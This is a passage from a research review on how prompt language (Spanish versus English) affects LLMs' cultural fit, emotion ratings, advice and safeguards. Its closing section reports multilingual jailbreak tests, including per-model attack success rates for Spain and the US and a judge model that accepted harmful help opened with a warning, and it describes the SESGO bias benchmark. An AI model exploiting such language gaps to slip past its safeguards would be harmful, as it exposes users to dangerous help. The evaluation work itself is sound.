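In the invented example below, the model reproduces both human patterns when every persona answers in English. The Mexican persona has the higher average rating and the wider gap between friendliness and pride. The last two rows show what happens if Spanish lowers every rating by half a point, or if it halves every rating's distance from 3.5, the middle of the scale.

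| Persona and language | Friendliness | Pride | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American, English | 4.6 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 0.6 |
| Mexican, English | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Mexican, Spanish, all ratings lower by 0.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Mexican, Spanish, all ratings half as far from 3.5 | 4.25 | 3.75 | 4.0 | 0.5 |

A uniform shift could explain the wrong result on expressiveness, because it makes the Mexican persona look less expressive than the American one, but it leaves the gap between friendliness and pride at 1.0 and so could not explain the wrong result there. A compressed scale could explain both, because it lowers the average to 4.0 and narrows the gap to 0.5. It lowers the average only when most ratings start above the middle of the scale, since ratings below 3.5 would rise. In either case, prompting the Mexican persona in English would raise the score even if the model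 had no more information about Mexico in English than in Spanish.

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling found a broadly similar language effect in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026). They asked four models to estimate how people in Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey would rate behaviors such as arguing or laughing out loud in particular situations. They asked about all four countries in English, then about each country in its own language, and finally about all four countries in each of the four languages.

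With English prompts, GPT-5.4 estimated differences between four countries that were 36% as large as those in a human survey. With prompts in each country's own language, they were 75% as large. The whole increase came from using a different language for each country, so it is not evidence of better cultural knowledge. When GPT-5.4 answered about all four countries in Portuguese, or in German, Chinese or Turkish, the differences again averaged 36%.

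For Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, more than half of the increase remained when the countries shared a language. But the larger differences weren't reliably more accurate, because the match with the surveyed differences didn't improve by clearly more than chance could explain in any of the four models. Eriksson and colleagues did not include Spanish in this part of the test, and their models estimated other people's ratings instead of role-playing a person. Still, their result shows that comparing countries across languages can create differences that disappear within one language.

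The emotion study's other results count against the simplest version of this explanation, in which Spanish compresses all ratings equally. If that were so, the Latin American personas should have had narrower gaps between emotions throughout. Yet after success in an exam, the models gave those personas a larger gap between pride and friendliness than the American persona. When something bad had happened to friends or family, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Phi leaned more strongly towards anger over guilt for the Latin American personas. The models also spread their answers over slightly more of the scale for the Mexican and Chilean personas than for the American one. This is weak evidence, because the measure of spread counts how many different ratings a model uses and ignores how far apart they are. Answers of 3, 4 and 5 in equal numbers count as more varied than an even split between 1 and 6.

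Spanish could still have affected some emotions more than others, and the prompt's wording gives reasons to suspect this. The Spanish version begins with the informal command *imagina* ("imagine") but later uses the formal *responda* ("answer"). Its sentence *Es una persona mexicana* can mean either "You are a Mexican person" or "He or she is a Mexican person." For "rating" it uses *valuación*, a word more common in property appraisals than in questionnaires, where *calificación* or *puntuación* would be usual. The English prompt asks about feeling "ashamed," while the Spanish one asks about *vergüenza*, which can also mean embarrassment.

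The prompt probably mixes informal and formal address because the team took the informal opening from the human questionnaire and added its own formal instructions. A Mexican reader would easily understand the prompt, but models can be more sensitive to wording. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn cite work by Röttger and colleagues showing that paraphrasing a question can change a model's answer. With 190 nearly identical answers to each prompt, even a small, consistent shift can produce a significant difference.

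Careful translation doesn't remove the problem entirely. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found that the World Values Survey, a large international study of people's beliefs, asks about "having casual sex" in English but about sex outside marriage in Arabic. A better Spanish prompt would still be easy to try and might recover some of the gain from English.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

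The way to separate culture from language is to run every persona in both languages. Let R(p, l) be a model's average rating for persona p in language l. The main run compared R(Mexican, Spanish) with R(American, English). The difference between them has two parts:

[R(Mexican, Spanish) − R(American, Spanish)] + [R(American, Spanish) − R(American, English)]

The first bracket is the difference between the model's Mexican and American personas when both answer in Spanish. The second is the effect of Spanish on the American persona. The study had no American persona in Spanish, so it could measure only the sum of the two.

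In the invented example with the compressed scale, the American persona's ratings in Spanish would be 4.05 for friendliness and 3.75 for pride, with an average of 3.9 and a gap of 0.3. The Mexican persona's average of 4.0 and gap of 0.5 would both be larger, as they should be. The score depends only on the direction of each difference, so the model would get full marks on both comparisons. If the model instead had less knowledge of Latin Americans in Spanish, it would still get the comparisons wrong with both personas in Spanish.

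The experiment should also include prompts with no persona. These would show how much Spanish alone changes the ratings, and whether it brings them closer to the answers people gave in Mexico and Chile. They are also more like ordinary use, since people who write to an assistant in Spanish often don't mention a country.

Three personas and a version without a persona, each in two languages, make eight combinations. Bhattacharyya and colleagues have run five. The remaining three are the American persona in Spanish and the prompts without a persona in each language. With 48 prompts, 190 repetitions and six models, these would require another 164,160 answers, as many as the main run.

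If the American persona's ratings fell in Spanish, the design would not show whether the model was using the scale differently or treating an American who answers in Spanish as partly Latin American. Asking for ratings with no cultural content, such as how heavy various objects are, would help to distinguish these explanations.

Other researchers have used similar designs. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) combined English and Chinese prompts with an American persona, a Chinese persona or no persona. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) also varied language and persona separately, and its World Values Survey results suggested that prompting in a persona's language helped models adopt that persona. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) gave models the same descriptions of survey respondents in Lithuanian and English, so that any differences in the answers would come from language.

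The closest parallel to the emotion study comes from Arabic. In *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026), Asseri and Asseri tested JEV, a model that gives a probability for each answer option instead of writing text. It answered a questionnaire on cultural values as Saudi personas, as American personas and with no persona, in English and Arabic. They compared the difference between its answers as Saudi and American personas with published differences between the two countries.

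The Saudi and American personas differed in roughly the published direction in both languages. Along that direction, the difference was 87% of the published size in English and 62% in Arabic. For example, when asked in English whether people should never break an organization's rules, the Saudi personas agreed more strongly than the American ones, but in Arabic both gave the same answer.

A compressed scale can explain this result, but a uniform shift between languages can't, because both personas answered in the same language. With the prompt format its maker recommends, JEV was less confident in Arabic, meaning that its probabilities were spread more evenly over the options. This tends to pull the average answer towards the middle of the scale.

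Asseri and Asseri also combined a persona description in one language with questions in the other. The smaller difference in Arabic came mainly from the language of the questions. This suggests that the cause is how the model reads and answers the items, rather than a failure to recognize "a young female from Saudi Arabia" when the description is in Arabic. When prompts included no persona, JEV's answers were closer to those of its American personas than to those of its Saudi ones in both languages, so writing to it in Arabic was not enough to produce Saudi answers.

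The larger difference in English did not make JEV more accurate overall. When Asseri and Asseri also counted errors in other directions, such as Saudi personas who cared too little about the long term, the total error in English was 62% of the size of the published differences, compared with 60% in Arabic. As with the emotion scores, cultural fit involves more than a clearer contrast between nationalities.

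Their statistical approach would also suit a repeat of the emotion study. They used twelve matched descriptions for each nationality, varying age and gender, and based their margins of error on differences between these descriptions rather than treating repeated answers to the same prompt as independent. Running one description of a Mexican 190 times shows how consistent the model's answers are, but gives little evidence of whether the result would hold for a Mexican grandmother or a young man.

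### From role-played ratings to Spanish-language assistants

Based on the language test, Bhattacharyya and colleagues warn that offering a service in Spanish doesn't ensure that the way it expresses emotion will suit Latin American users, and that it could even do worse than the same service in English. This warning is tentative because the study included no conversations between an assistant and a user.

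The warning should worry developers more if a model draws on less knowledge of Latin American norms in Spanish, because its consoling messages could then be worse as well as its ratings. If the model only uses the 1-to-6 scale differently in Spanish, the problem might disappear when it replies in words.

The survey also measured how strongly people would show their own emotions, not what they would like to hear from someone else. For the imaginary woman in Guadalajara, an accurate rating would indicate how much frustration she might show when discussing her brother's exam with her family. A good reply might acknowledge that frustration, calm it or turn to what her brother needs. Knowing her likely emotions would help an assistant choose, but an assistant that can play a Mexican accurately could still give her bad advice.

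Telling a model where a user comes from can also have a different effect from asking it to play someone from there. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026), Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues asked four models 101 questions about values, with prompts for thirteen combinations of country and language, including Spanish for Argentina, Colombia and Mexico. One version of the prompt told the model which country the user came from, another told it to answer as a person from there, and a third asked it to predict such a person's answer.

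The researchers tested three versions of the prompt and measured how much closer each brought the model's answers to people's answers, compared with an English prompt that named no country. Distance was measured on a scale where 1 is the largest possible. For GPT-5.4, the average improvement was 0.007 when the prompt gave the user's country, 0.031 when the model played a person from that country, and 0.073 when it predicted that person's answer. The three versions ranked in the same order for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, but made almost no difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A role-play test may therefore overstate how much an assistant adjusts to a user whose country it knows.

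When the prompt gives the user's country, it isn't obvious which answer the model should aim for. Wedgwood and colleagues point out that the prompt doesn't ask the model to change its answer, and that whether it should is a matter of judgment. A Mexican user who asks for an opinion may not want the average Mexican opinion.

Tests of advice are closer to ordinary use, and they don't show a consistent advantage for English. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) kept the user's stated country the same and compared advice in English and the local language. Across countries including Mexico, using the local language made Claude's advice more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist, and had no significant effect on GPT-5.4's. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compared advice a model wrote in another language with advice it wrote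 in English when told to play a native speaker of that language. The two differed, but the paper did not test which was closer to how real speakers would respond.

In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), Tao, Viberg and colleagues found that models' survey answers resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, but they urged caution in generalizing from such answers to wider uses of the models. The emotion study gives developers good reason to test their Spanish-language assistants, but no reason yet to think that English would serve Latin American users better. A direct test would give an assistant the same personal messages in Spanish and English, state the user's country in both, and have people in Mexico and Chile judge the replies without knowing each reply's original language.

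## Whether the local language helps in other tests

Researchers have compared English prompts with local-language ones since at least 2023, and their results conflict. In some tests, prompting in a country's own language made a model match the people who live there more closely. In others it made the match worse, and in several it made little difference. Most of these tests leave out Spanish, and few give separate results for a Latin American country.

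### Emotional norms in 2023

In *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural* (2023), Havaldar, Rai and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 nineteen questions about everyday situations, such as how they would feel if guests kept their shoes on indoors. They indicated the culture either by adding a sentence such as "You live in China" to an English prompt or by writing the prompt in Chinese without naming a country. They did the same for Japanese and Spanish. Two volunteers fluent in each language rated the answers from 1 to 7 for how closely they matched what a native speaker would say.

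Chinese and Japanese prompts produced less fitting answers than English prompts that named the country. The models also did better overall in English and Spanish than in Chinese and Japanese. Havaldar and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 answered in Japanese like an American who speaks the language fluently but doesn't know the culture.

The test shows less about language than this suggests, because the English prompt stated where GPT-4 was supposed to live, while the Chinese prompt indicated it only through the language. Perhaps GPT-4 could draw on just as much information about China in Chinese but didn't treat the language as a sign that it was supposed to live there. Translation may also have distorted some answers. When asked in Japanese about confronting a friend at the friend's home, GPT-4 answered that it would be fun and exciting. The prompt used the word *taiketsu*, which can also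 mean a contest, so the model may have been describing a game.

Havaldar and colleagues' evidence on Spanish comes mainly from an older kind of model, which turns each phrase into a list of numbers so that phrases with similar meanings get similar lists. They measured the distances between 271 emotions in English and in Spanish, then correlated the two sets of distances. The correlation was 0.22 with separate models for English and Spanish, and 0.63 with one model trained on many languages. The Spanish distances also changed far more than the English ones in the shared model, which suggests that shared training shifted Spanish emotion words toward an English pattern. However, the separate models are an unreliable baseline, because they learned from different kinds of text and their correlation was −0.22 with another measure of distance.

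### Mexican answers to 400 questions

Belay, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of language from the effect of country in *CuLEmo* by testing models in each language with and without the sentence "You live in Mexico" or its equivalent for another country. They wrote 400 questions in English about topics such as family, food, dress and religion. One asked how a person would feel after not tipping a waiter. They translated the questions with Google Translate and had native speakers check the translations.

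At least five people from each of six countries, including Mexico, then answered each question by choosing joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt or neutral. The majority choice became the correct answer for that country. If there was no majority, two more people answered. The answers therefore come from the countries themselves, although the questions were originally in English.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Mexico when the prompt named the country. For the sentiment scores, the model only had to decide whether the feeling was positive, negative or neutral.

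| Model | Emotion, English | Emotion, Spanish | Sentiment, English | Sentiment, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64 | 65 | 72 | 75 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 62 | 64 | 69 | 71 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 61 | 61 | 72 | 75 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58 | 61 | 66 | 72 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 53 | 60 | 63 | 68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 58 | 56 | 66 | 66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56 | 57 | 64 | 68 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 37 | 55 | 60 |
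| Aya Expanse 8B | 37 | 47 | 45 | 57 |
| Aya 101 13B | 56 | 48 | 61 | 63 |
| Ministral 8B | 57 | 32 | 65 | 53 |

On the six-emotion test, seven models did better in Spanish, three in English and one did equally well in both. The averages were almost identical, at 53.6% in English and 53.5% in Spanish. Without Ministral, Spanish would be about two points ahead. Ministral scored 6% in Arabic, well below chance for six options, so its problem in other languages may have been following instructions rather than understanding culture. On the sentiment test, nine of the eleven models did better in Spanish.

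These differences are small. GPT-4's one-point lead on emotion, for example, amounts to four questions out of 400. The paper's summary is also inconsistent, since the abstract reports that English with a named country often works best, while the discussion recommends the local language for Spanish and German. The Spanish results somewhat support this advice, but German prompts did better than English ones in only three of the eleven models.

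A high score for Mexico doesn't necessarily show knowledge of Mexico, either. When Belay and colleagues asked the questions in English and named no country, GPT-4's answers matched the Mexican majority 63% of the time and the American majority 58%. For Claude 3 Opus, the figures were 59% and 52%. Americans had chosen "neutral" for about half of the questions, and the models probably chose it less often, which would lower their match with Americans. Germans chose "neutral" 87% of the time, so a program that always answered "neutral" would have beaten GPT-4's 51% for Germany.

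CuLEmo conflicts only partly with the April 2026 emotion study by Bhattacharyya and colleagues. All six models in the emotion study scored higher in English, whereas most of the models in CuLEmo did slightly better on Mexico in Spanish. But the English gains came entirely from comparisons between Latin Americans and European Americans. CuLEmo makes no such comparisons and only checks whether the model picks the answer most Mexicans picked. The emotion study's findings most like CuLEmo's test are those about which emotions rank higher within a group, and switching the Latin American prompts to English changed no model's score on them.

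CuLEmo also covers which emotion a person would feel, while the emotion study covers how strongly a person would show each one. A model could correctly predict that a Mexican would feel angry when someone insults a religion, but not how much of that anger they would show.

### Advice for a user from Mexico

Jeripity Venkata's April 2026 audit comes closer to ordinary use, because the models gave advice instead of playing a role. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash responded to ten dilemmas, such as whether to leave a degree that the user's parents had chosen and gone into debt for. Two other models scored each reply from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

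The design has four conditions: English or the local language, each with or without a sentence such as "I am from Mexico." English without a country is the same prompt for everyone, so it needed to run only once. The average scores for Mexico were:

| Prompt | No country named | "I am from Mexico" |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.23 | 3.50 |
| Spanish | 4.05 | 3.52 |

Naming a country in the prompt changed the score far more than switching languages did. It lowered the score by 0.73 in English and 0.53 in Spanish. Switching from English to Spanish lowered the score by 0.18 when the prompt named no country, but made almost no difference when it named one.

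Each figure averages 30 replies, ten from each model, so shifts in opposite directions could cancel out. Across all the countries with a stated label, the local language moved Claude towards collectivism and Gemini towards individualism by 0.14 points each. GPT-5.4 moved 0.09 points towards individualism, which was not significant but not much smaller than Gemini's shift. If the audit had applied the usual correction for running three tests, neither Claude's nor Gemini's result would have been significant, though Claude's would have only just missed the threshold. These shifts are also small on a five-point scale, so the contrast between Claude and Gemini needs to be replicated with more dilemmas before anyone relies on it.

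The results for Brazil don't follow the Mexican pattern. Adding "I am from Brazil" to a Portuguese prompt raised the score from 4.10 to 4.27, making the advice slightly more individualist. The English prompt with the same sentence scored 4.02. Each figure again rests on only 30 replies, but they give no reason to assume that a result for Mexico holds across Latin America.

None of these scores shows whether the advice suited Mexicans. To check this, the audit converts answers from the World Values Survey to the same 1-to-5 scale. On attitudes to authority, Mexico scores exactly 5.00, the individualist extreme. According to the paper, the national average reached the end of the survey's own scale, but that would require every Mexican respondent to have given the same extreme answer. More likely, the conversion set the least individualist national average to 1 and the most individualist to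 5. Mexico's 5 would then mean that it was more individualist than the other countries, whereas a 5 for a piece of advice means that the advice was strongly individualist, so the gap between the two scores would be a poor measure of fit.

Scoring across languages adds another uncertainty. The two judging models were given each user's country, and their scores agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.575. If they scored equivalent advice differently in Spanish and English, the difference would look like an effect of the prompt language. Jeripity Venkata recommends that future studies use native speakers to check the judges' scores.

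### Values surveys in Chinese and other languages

The effect of the prompt language can depend on whether the prompt also names a country. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* shows this with a 24-question values survey designed by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede. The survey scores countries on six dimensions, including individualism and attitudes to unequal power. The study measures fit as the total distance between a model's scores and a country's scores, so a lower number is better.

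Six models from OpenAI and DeepSeek answered in English and in simplified Chinese. Their combined distances from China were:

| Prompt | No country named | "An average person from China" |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1,350 | 948 |
| Chinese | 1,145 | 1,059 |

Without a persona, the models fit China better in Chinese than in English, but with a Chinese persona they fit it better in English. Adding the matching persona reduced the models' combined distance from China and the United States by 18.7% in English but by only 4.9% in Chinese. All of the improvement in English came from a closer fit with China. The American persona made the fit with the United States slightly worse, because most of the models were already close to American scores without it.

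The models also differed in ways the totals don't show. With a Chinese persona, four of the six models came closer to China in English, but GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 came closer in Chinese. The difference was large for GPT-4.1, whose distance from China was 93 in Chinese and 161 in English.

Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) used the same survey in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* but came to a different conclusion. They had ten models answer as an average person from each of 20 countries, in each of 20 languages. Models typically fitted a country better in its own language. Averaged over all the countries, models made in the United States did better in English and Chinese, while Chinese-made models did slightly better in the other languages.

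The study included Spanish, but Spain was its only Spanish-speaking country. The researchers had looked for languages that have many native speakers and belong mainly to one country, and Spanish doesn't meet the second condition. If models fit Spain well when prompted in Spanish because they treat the language as a cue for Spain, that could even be a bad sign for a user in Chile.

### Countries that share a language

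Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, studied a language that, like Spanish, many countries share. They tested 26 models on 864 survey questions about values and opinions in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. The prompts were in English or in the local language, which was Arabic, Persian or Turkish. The score for each answer was

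1 − |ŷ − y| / (y_max − y_min)

Here ŷ is the model's answer, y is the average answer in the country, and the denominator is the length of the response scale. A perfect match scores 1.

Switching to the local language lowered the score by 0.050 on average. On a question with answers from 1 to 4, that puts a model's answer another 0.15 points away from the national average. Nearly every model did worse, including some built specifically for Arabic. The loss was smallest in Arabic and larger in Persian and Turkish.

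In the local language, models also refused less often when told to imagine being a person from the country, but more often when asked how an average person there would respond. This complicates the comparison, since refused questions can't be scored and the two languages may be scored on different questions. Zahraei and colleagues also caution that they can't separate cultural understanding from general ability in these languages, which is weaker in most of the models.

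The findings on Arabic may matter more for Latin America. When prompted in Arabic, models gave the same answer for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5% of the questions, compared with 46.5% in English. People's survey answers differed noticeably between those countries. The prompts named the country in both languages, but the Arabic ones seem to have produced a general "Arab" answer that partly overrode the country named. The problem was much smaller in ALLaM-7B, one of the models built for Arabic.

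Eriksson and colleagues ran a similar check in their study of everyday norms. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia had completed the same Arabic questionnaire, so differences in translation could not explain differences in their answers. None of the four models reproduced the difference between the two countries' answers, in either English or Arabic.

Spanish prompts could have the same effect on answers about Mexico, Chile and Argentina, producing a general Latin American answer or even one that fits Spain. A fairly simple test would be to ask about each country in both languages and count how often different countries get identical answers in each language. The effect might well be weaker than in Arabic, because models generally handle Spanish better.

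The local language did help in another part of the everyday-norms study. Eriksson and colleagues asked the models to estimate ratings of 30 situations in 16 societies, first in English and then in the language of each society's survey. The average error was lower in the local language for all four models, by between 0.02 and 0.11 points on a scale spanning five points. The largest gain was about 0.02 of the scale, less than half of the 0.05 that Zahraei's models lost.

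### Symptoms of depression

In *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?*, Sakai, An and colleagues (2025) tested a cultural difference from clinical psychology. Depressed patients in East Asia tend to report more physical symptoms, such as fatigue and poor sleep, while Western patients emphasize emotional ones, such as sadness. The researchers gave each model the persona of a depressed person from one of three Western countries (the United States, Canada and Australia) or three Eastern ones (Japan, China and India), and had it choose from a list of 14 symptoms.

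The test combined five models, three limits on the number of symptoms and two prompt styles, giving 30 settings. In English, the models reproduced the clinical pattern in only three of them. When the Eastern personas answered in Japanese, Chinese or Hindi, the fit improved in 15 of the 30 settings, with no significant change overall (p = 0.90). The fit improved in every setting for a small DeepSeek model and got worse in every setting for GPT-4o.

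The Western personas always answered in English, so language and persona changed together, as in the main run of the emotion study. The local languages made the groups' answers less alike in 28 of the 30 settings. But as in Eriksson and colleagues' test of norms, the larger differences weren't reliably more accurate.

The models also had strong preferences that changed little with language or nationality. They chose fatigue and depressed mood by far the most often in both English and the local languages. The study includes no Latin American personas, and Sakai and colleagues note that researchers know little about how Latin Americans express depression. The results therefore can't show whether a model would recognize depression in a message from a Latin American user.

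### Why the results conflict

*CulturALL* (2026), which used practical tasks involving local culture in 14 languages, also found a clear advantage for the local language. Accuracy fell to 36.4% when the researchers translated the prompts into English, a drop the paper reports as 8.08%.

The table compares the tests that measure fit or accuracy. It leaves out the audit of advice because of the problem with its survey scale.

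| Test | Task | Measure of a good answer | Local language compared with English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Havaldar and colleagues | Describe a feeling | Ratings by two fluent speakers | Worse in Chinese and Japanese |
| Belay and colleagues | Choose an emotion | Majority choice in the country | About equal for Mexico |
| *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* | Answer a values survey | National scores | For China, better without a persona and worse with one |
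| Sukiennik and colleagues | Answer a values survey | National scores | Usually better |
| Zahraei and colleagues | Answer opinion surveys | National averages | Worse |
| Eriksson and colleagues | Estimate ratings of behavior | National averages | Slightly better |
| Sakai and colleagues | Choose symptoms | Clinical difference between East and West | No overall change |
| *CulturALL* | Practical cultural tasks | Correct answers | Better |
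| Bhattacharyya and colleagues | Rate emotions | Patterns within and between groups | Worse in Spanish |

Two studies used Hofstede's survey and reached different conclusions about personas in the local language, so the task can't be the whole explanation. The studies differed in their models, countries and temperature settings. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* used a temperature of 2 to make the answers vary, while Sukiennik and colleagues used 0.

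The original language of the questions may matter more. CulturALL's prompts were written in the local languages and then translated into English, while those in CuLEmo and the audit of advice were written in English first. A translation can lose details or shift the meaning of a word, which gives the original language an advantage. None of these tests checked this by reversing the direction of translation, although that would take little work.

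How much the local language can help also depends on how well the models' default answers already fit the country. In the Hofstede survey, models answering in English with no stated country were far from China, so Chinese prompts had a lot of room to improve the fit. In CuLEmo, the default answers in English already matched the Mexican majority better than the American one. Spanish therefore had less room to improve the fit, and only four of ten models did better in Spanish when no country was stated.

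Models' weaker general ability in Persian and Turkish probably explains part of the loss in those languages, but language ability is a weaker explanation for Spanish. The more capable models in CuLEmo answered as accurately in Spanish as in English, or slightly more so. Gemini 2.5 Flash is newer than any of those models, so poor Spanish is unlikely to be what held it back in the emotion study.

Knowing who made a model doesn't help much to predict the effect of using the local language. The small DeepSeek model chose more fitting symptoms in the local languages, but DeepSeek-V3, when given a Chinese persona, was further from Chinese values in Chinese than in English. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 moved in opposite directions on the same test. A developer would have to test each new model in Spanish rather than rely on results from an earlier one.

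The evidence on Mexico is more consistent than the table suggests. When the prompt named the country, models chose the majority emotion about equally often in both languages, and their advice scored almost the same on average. English had a clear advantage only in the emotion study's comparisons with an American persona that always answered in English. These results favor the explanation that Spanish changed how the models used the rating scale over the explanation that they know much less about Mexico in Spanish. This isn't settled, because CuLEmo tested older models and had no questions about how strongly Mexicans would show each emotion.

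## How refusals and bias safeguards carry over from English to Spanish

A model should refuse to help with fraud in both Spanish and English, even though cultural fit may require different answers to other questions. The most alarming results on safety outside English concern low-resource languages, which have little text for training. Spanish has plenty, which may be why few researchers have measured safeguards in Spanish separately. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of nearly 300 publications on language-model safety, which found that more than 90% did not cover languages other than English.

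A safeguard can fail by letting a model help with something harmful or by making it refuse a harmless request, which developers call over-refusal. Training against stereotypes can also fail in two ways. A model may guess that a poor man is the thief when the text doesn't say who it was, or decline to name the thief when the text clearly identifies him.

### Official tests without Spanish

In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), government bodies from eight countries and the European Union tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. They tested the models in English, French, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Cantonese, Malay, Farsi, Swahili and Telugu, but not in Spanish.

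The full English set had 699 prompts on violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its rules). The teams translated all or part of it into each language. An answer was acceptable if it was relevant and did not help with the harm. A third model judged the answers first, then people who knew the language checked them, and their verdict overrode the model's.

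Across the languages, an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The report doesn't specify which model is which. The other languages tended to score slightly below English, and all stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English result. The gap was larger for jailbreaks, where only about half of the answers in Japanese, Korean and Swahili were acceptable for at least one of the models. On privacy, however, English scored below the best of the other languages, by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other.

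French is the closest of these languages to Spanish in grammar and the amount of text available. It was also the only one besides English in which the models never mixed in another language. This suggests that Spanish would have shown a modest gap too, at least in these two models, which are now old.

Most other safety tests use a model as judge, so the human checks matter for interpreting their results. The judging model and the human annotators disagreed on 8.3% of answers in French and 18.9% in Japanese. When they disagreed, the answer had usually opened with a warning but then given harmful help, and the judging model accepted it because of the warning.

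Translated prompts can also stop being harmful when they are used in another country. The Canadian team found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer worked as a test in Canada, where the copyright expired in 2016. Spanish is spoken in some twenty countries with different laws, so a correct refusal in one could be an over-refusal in another.

Anthropic's published refusal tests also leave out Spanish. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives pooled September results for Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. On the Claude website, the model handled 99.53% of harmful requests safely and refused 0.34% of harmless ones. Without the website's standing instructions, it handled 94.67% of harmful requests safely and refused no harmless ones. The
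 second pair of figures is relevant to a company in Mexico or Chile that builds its own service on the model, because it would have to write its own instructions. Anthropic released an upgraded model in November (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

A pooled figure can hide poor performance in one language. If each of the seven languages had the same number of prompts and all the failures on the website were in one of them, that language would score 96.7% and the rest 100%. A gap between languages is plausible because refusal rates do vary by language, as they did in Arabic, Persian and Turkish in Zahraei and colleagues' surveys. Anthropic tested the model's general knowledge in 42 languages, compared with seven for refusals.

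### Attacks written for Spain

Choi and colleagues give separate figures for Spanish, but only for Spain. They wrote different prompts for each of ten countries, in the country's main language. The 450 attacks for each country cover 50 kinds of harm, of which 25 are shared by all ten countries and 25 are specific to that country. Two native speakers per country, who had each lived there for at least 15 years, helped select the material.

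The table shows how often the attacks succeeded against ten leading models, with the prompts for Spain in Spanish and those for the United States in English. An attack counts as a success even if the model gave only partial or indirect help.

| Model | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 19.6% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.8% | 30.4% |
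| Grok 4.20 | 48.2% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.2% | 40.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.8% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 62.4% | 37.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96.4% | 94.0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98.9% | 99.3% |
| Average | 48.3% | 34.5% |

Few of these models have a gap close to the average of about 14 points. The two Claude models refused nearly every prompt in both languages, and Opus 4.6's gap is one prompt out of 450. Llama and Mistral complied almost every time in both. The average gap comes from the other six models, and Grok alone accounts for a third of it. For a user in Spain, switching assistants could therefore change safety much more than switching from Spanish to English.

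These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because every attack in the set had already worked on one of three older models, two from OpenAI and one from Google. The attacks are probably more effective against newer models from those two companies, which may make other companies' models look safer than they are.

The gap also can't be attributed to language alone, because the Spanish and American prompts differ in content, and one set may be harder to refuse. Subject matter doesn't seem to be the main reason, since attacks on country-specific themes succeeded only slightly more often than attacks on shared themes (45.3% against 44.2%, averaged over all countries). But Choi and colleagues also added local details to the shared themes, so this comparison probably understates the effect of local content. Translating the Spanish attacks into English and the American ones into Spanish would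 better isolate the effect of language.

Language is the most likely explanation for Grok's results, since attacks succeeded 3.1% of the time in English and at least 21% in every other language. GPT-5.4 doesn't fit that pattern, because it resisted the German and Turkish attacks better than the American ones.

On a general knowledge test with the same questions in every language, the ten models averaged 87.7% in Spanish, second only to English at 89.2%, so poor Spanish can't explain the results for Spain. The attacks succeeded more often in Spain than in Indonesia (38.7%) or Türkiye (39.1%), even though the models scored lower on the knowledge test in those countries' languages. Being a high-resource language evidently doesn't guarantee Spanish the same protection as English, and users can't judge an assistant's safeguards by its fluency in Spanish.

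### Latin American stereotypes

A safeguard against bias usually has to work without a refusal, because the model should answer the question without relying on a stereotype. *SESGO* (Robles, Bernal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models do this, using 4,156 Spanish prompts about gender, race, class and national origin. The team, most of whom work in Bogotá, started from sayings and social media posts that express common Latin American prejudices. One saying, *indio comido, indio ido*, implies that Indigenous people leave as soon as someone has fed them. About 2,500 of the prompts are new, and the rest adapt BBQ, an English test of bias in the United States, using stereotypes that also exist in Latin America.

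Each scenario has an ambiguous version and a clear one. In an invented example, money goes missing from a shop in Bogotá where a Venezuelan and a Colombian work, and the model must say who took it. The ambiguous version gives no further information, so the right answer is "unknown." The clear version adds that a camera filmed the Colombian taking the money, so the right answer is the Colombian. Each version also comes with a favorable question, such as which of the two is honest, to detect models that name the same group whatever the question.

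Robles and colleagues combine accuracy and the direction of the errors in one score:

b = ±√((1 − a)² + (F_T − F_O)²)

Here a is the share of correct answers, F_T is the share of all answers that are wrong and harm the marginalized group, and F_O is the share that are wrong and harm the other group. A perfect model scores 0. A positive score means the errors mostly harm the marginalized group, and a negative score means they mostly harm the other group.

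The team ran the adapted prompts in both English and Spanish. They left out BBQ's questions about national origin because those did not suit Latin America. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Ambiguous, English | Ambiguous, Spanish | Clear, English | Clear, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
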